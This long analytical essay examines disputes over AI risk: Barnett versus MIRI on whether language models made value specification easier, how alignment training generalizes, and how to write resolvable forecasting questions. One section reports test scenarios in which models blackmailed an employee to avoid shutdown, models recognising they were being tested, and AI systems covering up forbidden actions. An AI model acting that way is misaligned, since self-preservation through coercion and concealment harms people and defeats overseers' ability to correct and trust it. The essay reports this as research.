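Matthew Barnett started another argument in October 2023, seven months after conceding his bet. He thought OpenAI's GPT-4 was evidence against something that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long believed about how hard it is to give AI human values. They replied that he had misunderstood them. In the earlier disputes, people had written down at least some of their forecasts before they knew what would happen. This time, nobody at MIRI seems to have published a prediction about a system like GPT-4, so the two sides argued over essays and talks that were up to 16 years old.

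### What Barnett wanted MIRI to concede

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separated two problems: specifying a function that scores outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would, and building an AI that cares about getting a high score. Barnett thought MIRI had expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4 had shown the first to be easier than MIRI expected.

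He attributed to MIRI the view that an AI would pursue exactly the goal its programmers gave it, including whatever they got wrong. Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated this in a 2017 talk with a scene from *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Mickey's instructions had left out everything else he cared about, such as a dry floor. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

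Unlike the broom, GPT-4 usually did what people meant, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to describe an outcome to one of its successors, ask whether the outcome was good, and use the answers as a "human value function" about as good as human judgment.

He wanted MIRI to say only that alignment looked somewhat easier than before, because one of its two hard parts looked easier. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment was solved. Many readers thought he was accusing MIRI of thinking AI would fail to understand human values, so he later added a warning at the top of the post that he was not. A year later, he blamed the misreading on his own careless wording.

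### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that MIRI had always been concerned with an AI's preferences, not its ability to predict people. He said that, if asked, MIRI would have agreed that a superintelligence would be very good at predicting what humans would write. MIRI had not stressed this in every explanation, he said, because it did not foresee GPT-4, and "intermediate trajectories are harder to predict than endpoints".

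Soares said that the hard part of specifying values had always been singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning roughly that the results would still be good if a superintelligence pursued them as hard as it could. He contrasted this with everyday good sense, such as calling an ambulance when a woman is about to give birth and the car won't start. He also tried to restate Barnett's argument as the claim that if an AI can easily learn to answer questions of everyday good sense, human value may be more like the concept "diamond", which has a compact structure, than like random noise, which has to be copied piece by piece. Barnett replied that this was the closest of Soares's interpretations to his argument.

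But Soares estimated that the whole task of choosing something worth optimizing made up less than 20% of the alignment problem. Even if he granted that GPT-4 had solved that task, he could still think more than 80% of the difficulty remained, so accepting Barnett's point would not have changed his view of the problem much.

Part of the dispute was about the word "specification". Barnett took a specification of human values to be something that gives roughly the verdicts an ordinary person would give, while Soares meant a target that a superintelligence could safely pursue to the limit. Without the word, both could agree that GPT-4 gives sensible verdicts on everyday cases. They would still disagree about how much closer those verdicts bring anyone to a safe target, and about which meaning MIRI had been writing about.

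### What the old texts support

The texts clearly support MIRI on whether AI would understand people. Its 2017 technical agenda warned that an AI smart enough to work out the intended goal would not necessarily pursue it. For example, people know that sex evolved for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in an essay on the theme that "the genie knows but doesn't care", described a superintelligence that still follows a flawed goal long after it becomes able to understand human values fully.

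Several passages support Barnett's view that specification was expected to be hard. Bensinger's genie follows its goal too exactly, and the goal is flawed because its programmers did not understand human values well enough to write a better one. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In the 2017 talk, he said the critical work lay mostly in both designing a good process for learning values and connecting the AI's decisions to the result. These passages conflict with the claim that MIRI only ever worried about making AI care about human values.

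Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is harder to judge. In it, a person wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe wish would have to include all the judgments the wisher would make, a large but finite amount of information. Barnett took this to mean that an ordinary person's judgment was the standard. Yudkowsky has since added a note that the essay is about how much information human values contain, not about whether an AI could learn it.

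Yudkowsky's note is compatible with the text, but it doesn't remove the problem. MIRI's own technical agenda pointed out that nobody can write a rule for recognizing cats in pictures, though a program can learn to do it from examples. A concept can therefore be complex and still be easy to teach. But in a summary of five theses about AI, Yudkowsky had listed the complexity of human values among his reasons for expecting a large extra difficulty in making AI friendly. GPT-4 weakens that inference from complexity to difficulty, without undermining the claim that human values are complex.

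MIRI was most clearly wrong about the order of events. In 2010 someone remarked that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to get so good at language before it could match people in science, and that this changed some of their models. One commenter reconstructed an argument that depended on the order, in which weak AI would struggle with concepts such as happiness, and people would have little control over an AI's training by the time it understood what they want. Instead, AI learned to discuss happiness sensibly while developers could still retrain it.

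How much this should have changed anyone's mind depends on how likely MIRI considered it beforehand, and nobody wrote that down. Suppose an optimist in 2015 would have given a 50% chance that AI would judge everyday moral questions about as well as people do before it could outdo scientists. GPT-4 then favors the optimist's view by 5 to 1 if MIRI would have said 10%, but by only 1.25 to 1 if MIRI would have said 40%. The texts are consistent with either figure, and by 2023 both sides knew which one would help their case.

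A reader who reviewed Barnett's post suggested trusting someone who has just read the essays over someone who remembers them from 2008, even if the second person wrote them. That is good advice for establishing what the essays say, but rereading them can't recover a probability that the author never considered.

Another participant in the debate tried to get people to agree in advance on what would count as progress. They described a robot, built between 2024 and 2029, that cleans a room as its owner intends, breaks no vases and lets people switch it off. They asked whether everyone would then agree that a substantial part of the alignment problem, as people described it in 2019, had been solved. They thought everyone should agree but expected that some people would not.

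### Stating values, extracting them and acting on them

The question of whether language models refuted MIRI combines three claims, and people can test them separately.

| Claim | How to test it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI can state human values | Compare its verdicts on new cases with people's | Yes, for everyday cases |
| People can extract a usable specification from it | Use its judgments to train or select behavior, and check the results | Useful for training today's models; unknown for a superintelligence |
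| Training makes AI act on human values in new situations | Test it on situations unlike those in its training | Sometimes, depending on the training |

In a footnote, Barnett offered to bet with anyone who doubted that AI would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. The bet would have been resolvable, but it didn't address the central disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares expected capable AI to know what people value, so they had little reason to bet against him.

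A specification may be usable for some purposes and not others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about one purpose, training Anthropic's own models. They needed examples of an AI behaving well in ethical dilemmas. Selecting examples with a preference model, which is trained to score answers as people would, gave worse results than simply checking that the AI had not misbehaved. They think the preference model judged appropriate behavior poorly in such situations. In a method that worked much better, Claude drafted advice for people in ethical dilemmas, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Models trained on the rewritten advice misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% for models trained on the unrevised drafts.

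A language model's grasp of human values can therefore be a useful specification, as Barnett predicted, at least when people also write down principles for it to apply. Soares's standard is much harder to test. One critic of Barnett's post argued that GPT-4 had learned to give answers that people approve of, and that a far more powerful system would find outcomes that people approve of but that aren't good. Researchers could test a mild version of this by having an AI search for plans that a model rates highly, then giving people plenty of time to look for flaws in them. Bad plans would support Soares more than good plans would count against him, because a superintelligence could search much further.

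Barnett's argument also has a gap. He distinguished a value function from mere understanding because an AI that only understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. But a future model that people use as a value function could also lie. Its answers reliably specify human values only if it is motivated to answer honestly, and giving a model that motivation is part of the problem he had set aside.

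Both sides may also have overestimated how exactly human values must be specified. Yudkowsky has argued that slightly altering a correct description of human values could destroy most of what makes the future worthwhile. For instance, an AI given a description that left out people's dislike of boredom might have them replay one excellent experience forever. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, objected that such examples involve very particular kinds of small change. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety depends mainly on an AI rejecting any chance to go rogue, and much less on its wanting the same long-term future as people. If that is right, an AI with only a rough idea of human values could still be safe.

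### Training for one test and behaving well on others

The disagreement about making AI care about human values is the easiest to study with current models, because researchers can train a model in one kind of situation and test it in another. Kutasov and colleagues did this with a set of fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI working with a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which some models used to blackmail him.

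One model's written reasoning illustrates the distinction MIRI had insisted on. The model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but used it anyway, because its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests and it could not serve them once shut down. It could state the relevant value but did not act on it. It also behaved rather like Mickey's broom, pursuing an assigned goal far past what anyone intended. Barnett's claim that language models usually follow people's real intentions can still be true, since the researchers designed the scenario to elicit such behavior.

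They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in three such tests.

| Extra training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI does nothing wrong | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about ethics | 3%, or about 1% with more data |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | About 1% |

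The last two methods did equally well on the test but not on a broader automated audit, where training on dilemmas like those in the test hardly helped. The model trained on giving advice had the best overall audit score, although its training data was 28 times smaller and looked much less like the test. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in the models it released. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

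The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI behaving well, few of which were related to blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They concluded that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action.

These results partly support both sides. Good behavior on familiar cases did not ensure good behavior elsewhere, which someone with MIRI's view would worry about. But the methods that generalized best relied on the model's ability to understand written explanations of human values. Understanding those values does not guarantee that a model cares about them, but it seems to make caring easier to teach.

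Examples of good behavior can also fit more than one set of values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen. Developers therefore can't tell from good answers in familiar situations whether they have taught the right values.

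A commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a post about Anthropic's new methods, worried that Claude might have learned some proxy that only correlated with ethical behavior in training. Kutasov and colleagues found one sign that something was still missing. Their models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, and this difference persisted even in Opus 4.5.

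Models may also notice that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. When Claude declined to blackmail anyone in a test, the tool produced descriptions such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", even when Claude had written nothing similar. The translations may not be exact, but they make a low blackmail rate in tests weaker evidence that Claude would behave the same way in situations it believes are real.

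In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was still pessimistic about alignment training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that this training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people and computer systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is consistent with the May results, which showed that some training generalizes better than other training but did not show that any of it generalizes well enough.

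### When is the endpoint easier to predict than the path?

Yudkowsky's remark about trajectories and endpoints had come up before, in an argument about betting. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, complained that people rarely bet or give numbers on existential risk from AI. He had recently tried to agree on a bet with Soares, but the attempt "went nowhere". He thought it had been just as hard to get Yudkowsky to commit to specifics in the takeoff conversations with Christiano.

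Someone replied that Turner was asking for the wrong kind of prediction, because Yudkowsky claimed to know roughly where AI was heading, not how much progress each year would bring. Similarly, a person can use physics to predict that people will one day send a probe to the Moon, but not when, or what rockets will be able to do in five years. Yudkowsky had offered to bet against a collection of Christiano's predictions because he thought anyone who confidently forecasts a smooth path will sometimes be wrong.

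Turner was not persuaded. He answered that Yudkowsky's view either made no unusual predictions about the near term or made only ones that were hard to bet on. He contrasted this with his own belief in shard theory, an account of how training shapes an AI's values. He once abandoned the theory immediately because of an experimental result, and returned to it when he realized he had read the data backwards. He said he would think better of Yudkowsky's offer if it came with resolution criteria and a scoring rule.

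The reply to Turner is right that we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. We know that a marble dropped into a bowl will come to rest at the bottom, even if we can't predict its bounces. But we trust this forecast because we have tested gravity and friction many times. Physicists could likewise test the laws behind a Moon flight long before anyone built the rocket. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and the dispute is about whether training reliably gives an AI the goals its developers intend. The difficulty of predicting intermediate steps excuses Yudkowsky from forecasting next year's models, but it isn't evidence that he is right about the eventual outcome.

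The reply also fails when the argument for the final outcome depends on how AI develops along the way. If one reason to expect doom was that people would lose control of AI's training before AI understood them, then an AI that understands them early removes that reason. Someone who still expects doom has to rely more on the remaining reasons or become less confident.

Another test is whether a person would treat good and bad news consistently. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a superintelligence built with present methods would not care about people. They think there is an 80% chance that alignment training will generalize poorly in this year's models, and they would become 92% sure if it did. To be consistent, they must fall to 82% if it generalizes well, because 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 82 = 90. If they decide that today's models are too weak for good results to lower their confidence, Lindsey's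 report of poor generalization should not raise it.

Someone can expect AI to turn out badly and still think well of today's models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned". He said he would probably trust the values of Claude 3 Opus, if it could develop them under ideal reflection, over those of a typical person. He was still very worried about future models and explained why.

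Turner and Soares could have bet on how well a model's good behavior generalizes. A company would train a model by any method it liked, outsiders would invent situations unlike those in its training, and both men would forecast how often it misbehaved in them. If Soares expected serious trouble only from an AI capable of taking over, their forecasts might have been the same. In that case he could at least have said which abilities such an AI would need, and whether good behavior by a model with most of them would change his mind.

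## How much of the disagreement was verbal?

Barnett's argument with MIRI was partly about the word "specification", but one argument can't show how common such misunderstandings are. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to count them. The researchers used language models to analyze what guests said about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long interview show with many AI researchers and executives as guests. In the latest version of the study, conflicting definitions are the root cause of 4% of the disagreement about existential risk, compared with 17% in an earlier version.

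### Taking arguments apart

Truong and colleagues treat an opinion as a conclusion supported by five types of premises. These examples come from two guests: Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who finds extinction scenarios implausible, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence.

| Type of premise | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual | Jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements (LeCun) |
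| Forecast | AGI will come through gradual progress, not as a single event (LeCun) |
| Causal | One failure with superintelligence could be irreversible (Yampolskiy) |
| Definitional | Existential risk means that humanity is destroyed (Yampolskiy) |
| Moral | The destruction of humanity would be bad (Yampolskiy, implied) |

The analysis has five steps:

1. Language models divide each interview into topics and summarize what the guest said about AI.
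2. They rewrite each summary as conclusions with premises, adding any unstated premise that the argument needs.
3. They label each conclusion by topic, and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
4. They pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and set aside the pairs that don't conflict.
5. In the remaining pairs, they look for the root of the disagreement, a conflict between premises that doesn't depend on any earlier conflict.

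At most steps, two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final choice. The root of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy was that LeCun's premise was that people can control AI's behavior through design, while Yampolskiy's was that controlling AGI or superintelligence is impossible. The models classified this conflict as factual.

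The first version used 463 interviews recorded between 2018 and April 2025. It compared 26 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 43 pessimistic ones and found 1,072 conflicting pairs. A revision in September 2026 used 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, which gave 7,477 pairs. It also covered employment and social risks, such as people replacing human relationships with AI companions.

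| Root of the disagreement | Existential, first version | Existential, revised | Employment, revised | Social, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | 17.3% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |
| Factual | 18.8% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Forecast | 26.7% | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Causal | 36.9% | 40.2% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Moral or evaluative | 1.2% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |

(The published figures for the first version add up to slightly more than 100%.)

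For existential risk, the factual, forecast and causal shares hardly changed between versions, while the definitional share fell by 13 points and the moral share rose by 10. The line between definitional and moral disagreements is hard to draw. In the first version, the models gave the definitional label to LeCun's implied premise that scenarios based on false assumptions are implausible, though that premise has little to do with what any word means. In the revision, the researchers themselves had to classify a conflict between the investor Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky over whether the argument for AI risk is testable and coherent, and they called it evaluative. Different handling of such cases could explain part of the fall in the definitional share, though the revision also included many more arguments.

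Truong and colleagues found that, on existential risk, the two models identified the same conflict 74% of the time and, when they did, agreed on its type 85% of the time. The labels are fairly consistent, but two models can make the same mistake. In earlier research that Truong and colleagues cite, language models identified the sources of disagreement nearly as well as people did, but attributed too many conflicts to differing causal beliefs. Even a few such errors can greatly distort the share of a small category. If a tenth of the conflicts with other labels were really about definitions, the definitional share would rise from 4% to almost 14%.

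The method is also bad at detecting when people use a word differently without noticing. Speakers left about half of the definitional premises in the first version unstated, so the models had to guess them. Most guests were talking to Fridman rather than to each other, sometimes years apart, so their opponents couldn't ask what they meant. LeCun's premise about control concerns "AI behavior", while Yampolskiy's concerns "AGI or superintelligence". If LeCun meant systems that engineers improve step by step, and Yampolskiy meant something far beyond those, their "factual" conflict was partly verbal. Chalmers's elimination test could show whether it was, but someone would have to ask both men the follow-up questions.

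In the revised study, about 81% of the pairs that the models compared on existential risk remained in the analysis, but only 35% did on employment and 25% on social risks. Presumably the models found no conflict in most of the pairs that dropped out, for example because one guest was talking about productivity and the other about inequality. Two such people may use every word in the same way, so their dispute isn't verbal in Chalmers's sense. But they look like opponents if we know only that one is optimistic and the other pessimistic, and they stop looking like opponents once each says exactly what they are claiming.

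Many of the conflicts that remained would be hard to turn into forecasts. In the first version, Truong and colleagues sorted the root causes of disagreement about existential risk into 12 themes and judged that experiments or simulations could directly address only a few, such as the effects of regulation. They thought evidence could do little to settle whether the danger lies in human misuse or in advanced AI itself.

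### Other attempts to sort the disagreement

Another way to look for verbal disagreement is to fix the definition first and see whether people still disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) defined AGI for 111 AI experts as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The experts still fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. On a five-point scale, academics rated the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" 2.9 on average, and safety researchers rated it 1.3.

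These results suggest that much of the disagreement about risk isn't about the meaning of "AGI". But only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers. He also had no comparison group of people who weren't given the definition, so we can't tell how much disagreement the definition removed.

Field's survey suggests that some of the disagreement may also come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, rather than from verbal misunderstanding or a considered difference of opinion. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the phrase. It refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who don't know an argument haven't rejected it, and may agree or disagree after hearing it.

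The word "alignment" can hide a disagreement about facts. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people use the word for several ideals, and that work toward one can set back another. One ideal is avoiding an AI takeover. Almost nobody wants a takeover, so the paper concludes that researchers who prefer a different ideal must find one implausible. That conclusion is too strong, because a researcher could take the danger seriously but think that nothing useful can be done about it yet, or that enough people are already working on it. More precise terms would still clarify what each researcher is working on, but they wouldn't make researchers agree about which work is worth doing.

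Estimates of "P(doom)", a person's probability that AI will turn out catastrophically, are harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can cover extinction, permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization. Field cites Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and LeCun's of effectively zero. Specifying one of those outcomes probably wouldn't reconcile these two estimates, but the choice of outcome could greatly change the estimates of people with less extreme views.

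The share of the disagreement that was verbal depends on the scale used to measure it. One reader of the 2023 project with skeptics and concerned participants roughly shared the concerned group's probability of an extremely bad outcome, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely. Suppose such a person gives "doom" a 20% chance, meaning any extremely bad outcome, and a skeptic who means only extinction gives it 0.12%. Once both mean extinction, their numbers are 4% and 0.12%, and the gap shrinks from 19.9 percentage points to 3.9, so about 80% of it was verbal. In log-odds, only about a third of it was. Percentage points are better for comparing how many deaths each person expects, and log-odds are better for judging how much evidence it would take to bring them together.

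### The six cases compared

| Original dispute | Resolvable claim | What dissolved | Residual disagreement | Was the crux missed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Christiano: will takeoff be abrupt? | AI wins olympiad gold by 2025 | What "sooner" meant, and 2 of the 8 points between their forecasts of gold | 6 points on gold, no number for takeoff | Mostly |
| Barnett and Besiroglu: is dangerous AI three to seven years away? | AI passes two of seven milestones by 2026 or 2030 | Little | When high scores lead to danger or economic change | Yes |
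| Forecasters and experts: when will AGI arrive? | Written criteria on Metaculus and in surveys | Most of the three years between two Metaculus dates | Unknown, as different crowds answered different questions | Sometimes |
| Skeptics and concerned participants: will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100? | METR finds dangerous abilities by 2030 | Almost nothing, as they shared a definition from the start | 0.12% against 20% | Mostly |
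| *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*: is AI a normal technology? | "Strong AGI" arrives before 2029 | Whether today's AI is normal, and whether strong AGI would be | Whether anyone will build strong AGI within a decade | Yes, at the 2025 workshop |
| Barnett and MIRI: did language models refute early arguments? | AI tells good outcomes from bad about as well as people do | Part of the dispute over "specification" | How far good verdicts help in making a superintelligence safe | Yes |

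Only the olympiad bet gives a figure for how much of the disagreement was verbal, which was a quarter of the gap between two forecasts. The podcast study's 4% and 17% come from counting conflicts between premises, so averaging them with the olympiad figure would make no sense.

In these cases, much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive seems to come from different definitions of it, while disputes about long-run risk seem mostly to remain even when the claims are worded precisely.

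The best evidence about dates comes from Barnett, whose medians under two definitions were 22 years apart. That is nearly the whole range of the 2026 forecasts, so differing definitions alone could produce most of that range, although this doesn't prove that they did. The AI Impacts survey is a reason not to assume so, because no sharper definition of AGI would explain the 69-year gap between the answers to its two questions.

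The skeptics and the concerned group still differed on risk by a factor of about 170 after adopting a common definition. But the Forecasting Research Institute had recruited them because they disagreed. If it had recruited people who expected AGI before 2030 and people who expected it after 2070, and given them all one definition, it would probably still have found a large disagreement about dates. The two groups it did recruit were in fact 405 years apart on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future.

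How much of a dispute is verbal therefore probably depends more on how many different events its key word covers than on whether it is about dates or risks. "AGI" can mean passing college exams, doing all office work or transforming the economy, and these may happen decades apart. Among words about risk, "extinction" means one thing, but "doom" is as loose as "AGI". The podcast study fits this explanation. Definitional conflicts were rarest on employment, where most people know what losing a job means, and most common on social risks, where guests disagreed about whether a bond with a machine can be genuine. This is weak support, because the social figures come from only 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions.

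Some disputes don't fit the division into verbal and real. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, one scholar said that joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. The joint statement's agreement about AI before and after strong AGI is similar. Each side turned out to be right about a different period, and they could only still disagree about how soon the first period might end.

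### Which disputes get counted

All six cases are disputes that lasted long enough for people to write about them. People who define their terms and find that they agree rarely publish an essay about it. If half of all disputes are verbal, and people write up a tenth of those and half of the rest, only 17% of the published disputes will be verbal.

Failed attempts to agree on a bet also tend to go unpublished. We know about Turner and Soares's attempt only because Turner mentioned it while complaining about something else. If such attempts usually fail because both sides expect the same things to happen in the next few years, missed cruxes are even more common than the published cases suggest.

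The people in these cases are also unusual. Only two people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, and the median skeptic in the 2023 project spent 80 hours on the project. Someone who risks $500 on a claim has probably read the resolution criteria, and is less likely to be confused about a word than someone arguing on social media. The share of disagreement that is verbal is therefore probably higher in everyday arguments about AI than in any of these cases.

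Other biases make disagreements look more verbal than they are. Two sides who must agree on a question may settle on a safe one, and their similar answers can then be mistaken for a resolved dispute. The same problem occurs in consciousness research. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a project that tests rival theories against each other, explains that every theory needs a prediction for each experiment. Some theories can make one only by adding assumptions, so their supporters have little confidence in it. The search for tests that suit everyone can also lead to experiments on peripheral predictions. The mathematics olympiad was similarly peripheral to takeoff.

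Summaries can make the agreement sound firmer than it is. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, the two sides' joint statement, says only that AI might match experts on most benchmarks by 2028 and might still fail at simple errands at the end of 2029. An abstract of it in an online bibliography says that benchmarks "will likely saturate by 2028" and that AI will keep failing at routine tasks through at least 2029. Anyone using the abstract to count shared forecasts would include two that the signatories never made.

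The person who calls a dispute verbal is often a party to it. "You misunderstood me" is less painful to say than "I was wrong", so people whose predictions seem to have failed have a reason to find a misunderstanding. Their opponents have a reason to deny that there was one, because they want credit for being right. Yudkowsky and Barnett each interpret Yudkowsky's 2007 essay in a way that favors their own side of the argument. Either could still be right, but these incentives are a reason to give more weight to what people concede, as Barnett did about his careless wording and Bensinger did about how early AI mastered language.

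## Keeping a resolvable claim faithful to the dispute

In most of the six cases, the resolvable claim at least partly missed the dispute it came from. Carelessness explains some of this, but there is also a trade-off between rigor and relevance: the questions that are easiest to judge tend to be furthest from what people disagree about. Here are three questions about takeoff:

- Will takeoff be slow?
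- Will world output double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year?
- By the end of 2020, will an AI play the video game StarCraft II as well as DeepMind's AlphaStar, using less than $10,000 of computing?

People can't settle a bet on whether takeoff will be "slow" until they agree on what "slow" means. Christiano's question about doubling is precise and still close to the dispute, but forecasters may have to wait decades for the answer. The StarCraft question had a near deadline, but its answer would have provided almost no evidence about takeoff.

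The AI Forecasting Dictionary, released in 2019, used these examples to explain why good questions are hard to write. A single question could take many hours, and every forecasting project was repeating the same work. The dictionary was an open-source collection of definitions that question writers could cite by version number, so that later corrections would not change a question people had already answered. Anyone who used a word in a sense other than the dictionary's was supposed to mark it with a caret.

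Two people who cite the same dictionary entry are much less likely to have a verbal dispute, but a shared definition can still miss what they care about. The dictionary counted a job as automatable once a machine could outperform the median employee at up to 10,000 times the employee's cost. A machine that cost $500 million a year to do a $50,000 job would qualify. That definition is reasonable for someone asking what is technically possible but poor for someone worried about unemployment. The dictionary doesn't seem to have become a standard, since Metaculus and LEAP write their own definitions of AGI.

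Six practices can help people get more relevance without giving up much rigor.

| Practice | Failure it prevents | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for conditional forecasts before choosing a question | The answer changes nobody's mind | Long interviews and difficult estimates | One small study |
| Write down what each outcome would show | Each side reinterprets the result afterwards | Awkward commitments | Recommended only |
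| Use several proxies that fail in different ways | One faulty measure decides everything | More questions to write and judge | Recommended only |
| Pair a scoreable question with a direct one | Readers mistake one kind of forecast for another | A longer survey | Recommended only |
| Try the criteria on present systems and odd cases | An accident of wording decides the result | Longer rules | Examples, but no controlled test |
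| Name a judge, and say whether letter or spirit governs | People argue about the verdict instead | Trust in the judge | Examples, but no controlled test |

### Conditional forecasts before the question

Two people who want a good question should start from the larger claim they dispute, even if nobody can judge it yet. Each gives a probability for that claim, then forecasts it again under each possible answer to each candidate question, as participants in the 2023 project did. If no answer to a candidate question would change either person's forecast, they should drop that question.

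They should also check how far apart their forecasts would be after each outcome. Ana and Ben's test of office tasks would have changed both of their forecasts by the same amount, leaving them 15 points apart. A candidate question also shouldn't contain part of the larger claim. The forum post *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* bans questions whose criteria overlap with those of the larger claim, because their answers are informative only in a trivial sense. The post also points out that making conditional forecasts can improve the original forecast. For example, a person who begins with 10% may find that their conditional forecasts imply 13%.

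*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether interviews built around such forecasts produce better questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then described events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. The researchers offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable questions.

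The researchers turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions. For each one, the writers considered several wordings and imagined cases where a wording would produce a false yes or a false no. Eight superforecasters then made forecasts, which the researchers used to calculate each question's value of information. The forecasters also rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions with later deadlines, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The most informative interview question was about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response to them. It captured 6.3% of the value of knowing whether AI will cause extinction, compared with 0.28% for the most informative popular question.

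This is encouraging, but the comparison was easy, because people who write popular questions are not usually trying to find out about extinction. All eight forecasters doubted that AI would cause extinction, so the ninefold figure may not hold for people who are worried. The forecasters also differed greatly over which questions were informative. Many of the best questions ranked highly because one person found them very informative, and for every question someone expected to learn little or nothing. Value of information measures how much people expect to change their minds, and the researchers won't know until about 2030 whether they do.

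The method also took a great deal of work. To reduce it, the researchers asked the superforecasters for one-minute judgments to screen out weaker questions. This eliminated the question about large-scale deaths, which ranked highest after they added it back. They now suggest turning only one or two ideas from each interview into questions.

Language models may make good crux questions easier to write. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a 2023 forecasting event where half the attendees wrote crux questions and the other half judged them, along with questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5. The judges did not know who or what had written each question, and on average they rated the model's questions more informative. The test was very small, but today's models are far better than GPT-3.5.

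### What to write down besides the question

Christiano noted how an olympiad gold would change his view of takeoff, which showed readers that the bet was only a weak test of that view. Both sides can state in advance how each outcome would change their views, and can add one conclusion that the outcome would not justify. This takes little time but is uncomfortable, because they give up the chance to explain away a bad result. People can also misjudge what would change their minds, as several participants in the 2023 project did. McCaslin and colleagues want to check, when their questions resolve, whether forecasters change their views as they predicted.

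Using several proxies is better than using one only if they have different faults. Suppose each of three measures has a 20% chance of giving the wrong answer, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. If they always go wrong together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single measure.

A bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026 had this weakness. According to *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the person expecting a crash risked $5,000 to win $25,000, and needed at least two of these to happen:

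- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in some quarter.

All three of the bet's criteria measure revenue. One commenter, who still thought a crash fairly likely, later said that investment could slump across the industry while most customers kept paying for their subscriptions. Another thought the criteria had become practically impossible to meet because OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning so much. Replacing one of the revenue figures with a measure of investment or share prices would have made the bet a better test of what most people mean by a crash.

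The LEAP panel's question about which scenario its members would choose led some readers to mistake a predicted share of votes for a probability. Also asking people directly what they believe, as one critic suggested, makes this mistake harder. McCaslin and colleagues similarly asked each superforecaster for their own probability of extinction and, separately, for the probability they thought experts would give. Nobody has tested how much confusion this prevents.

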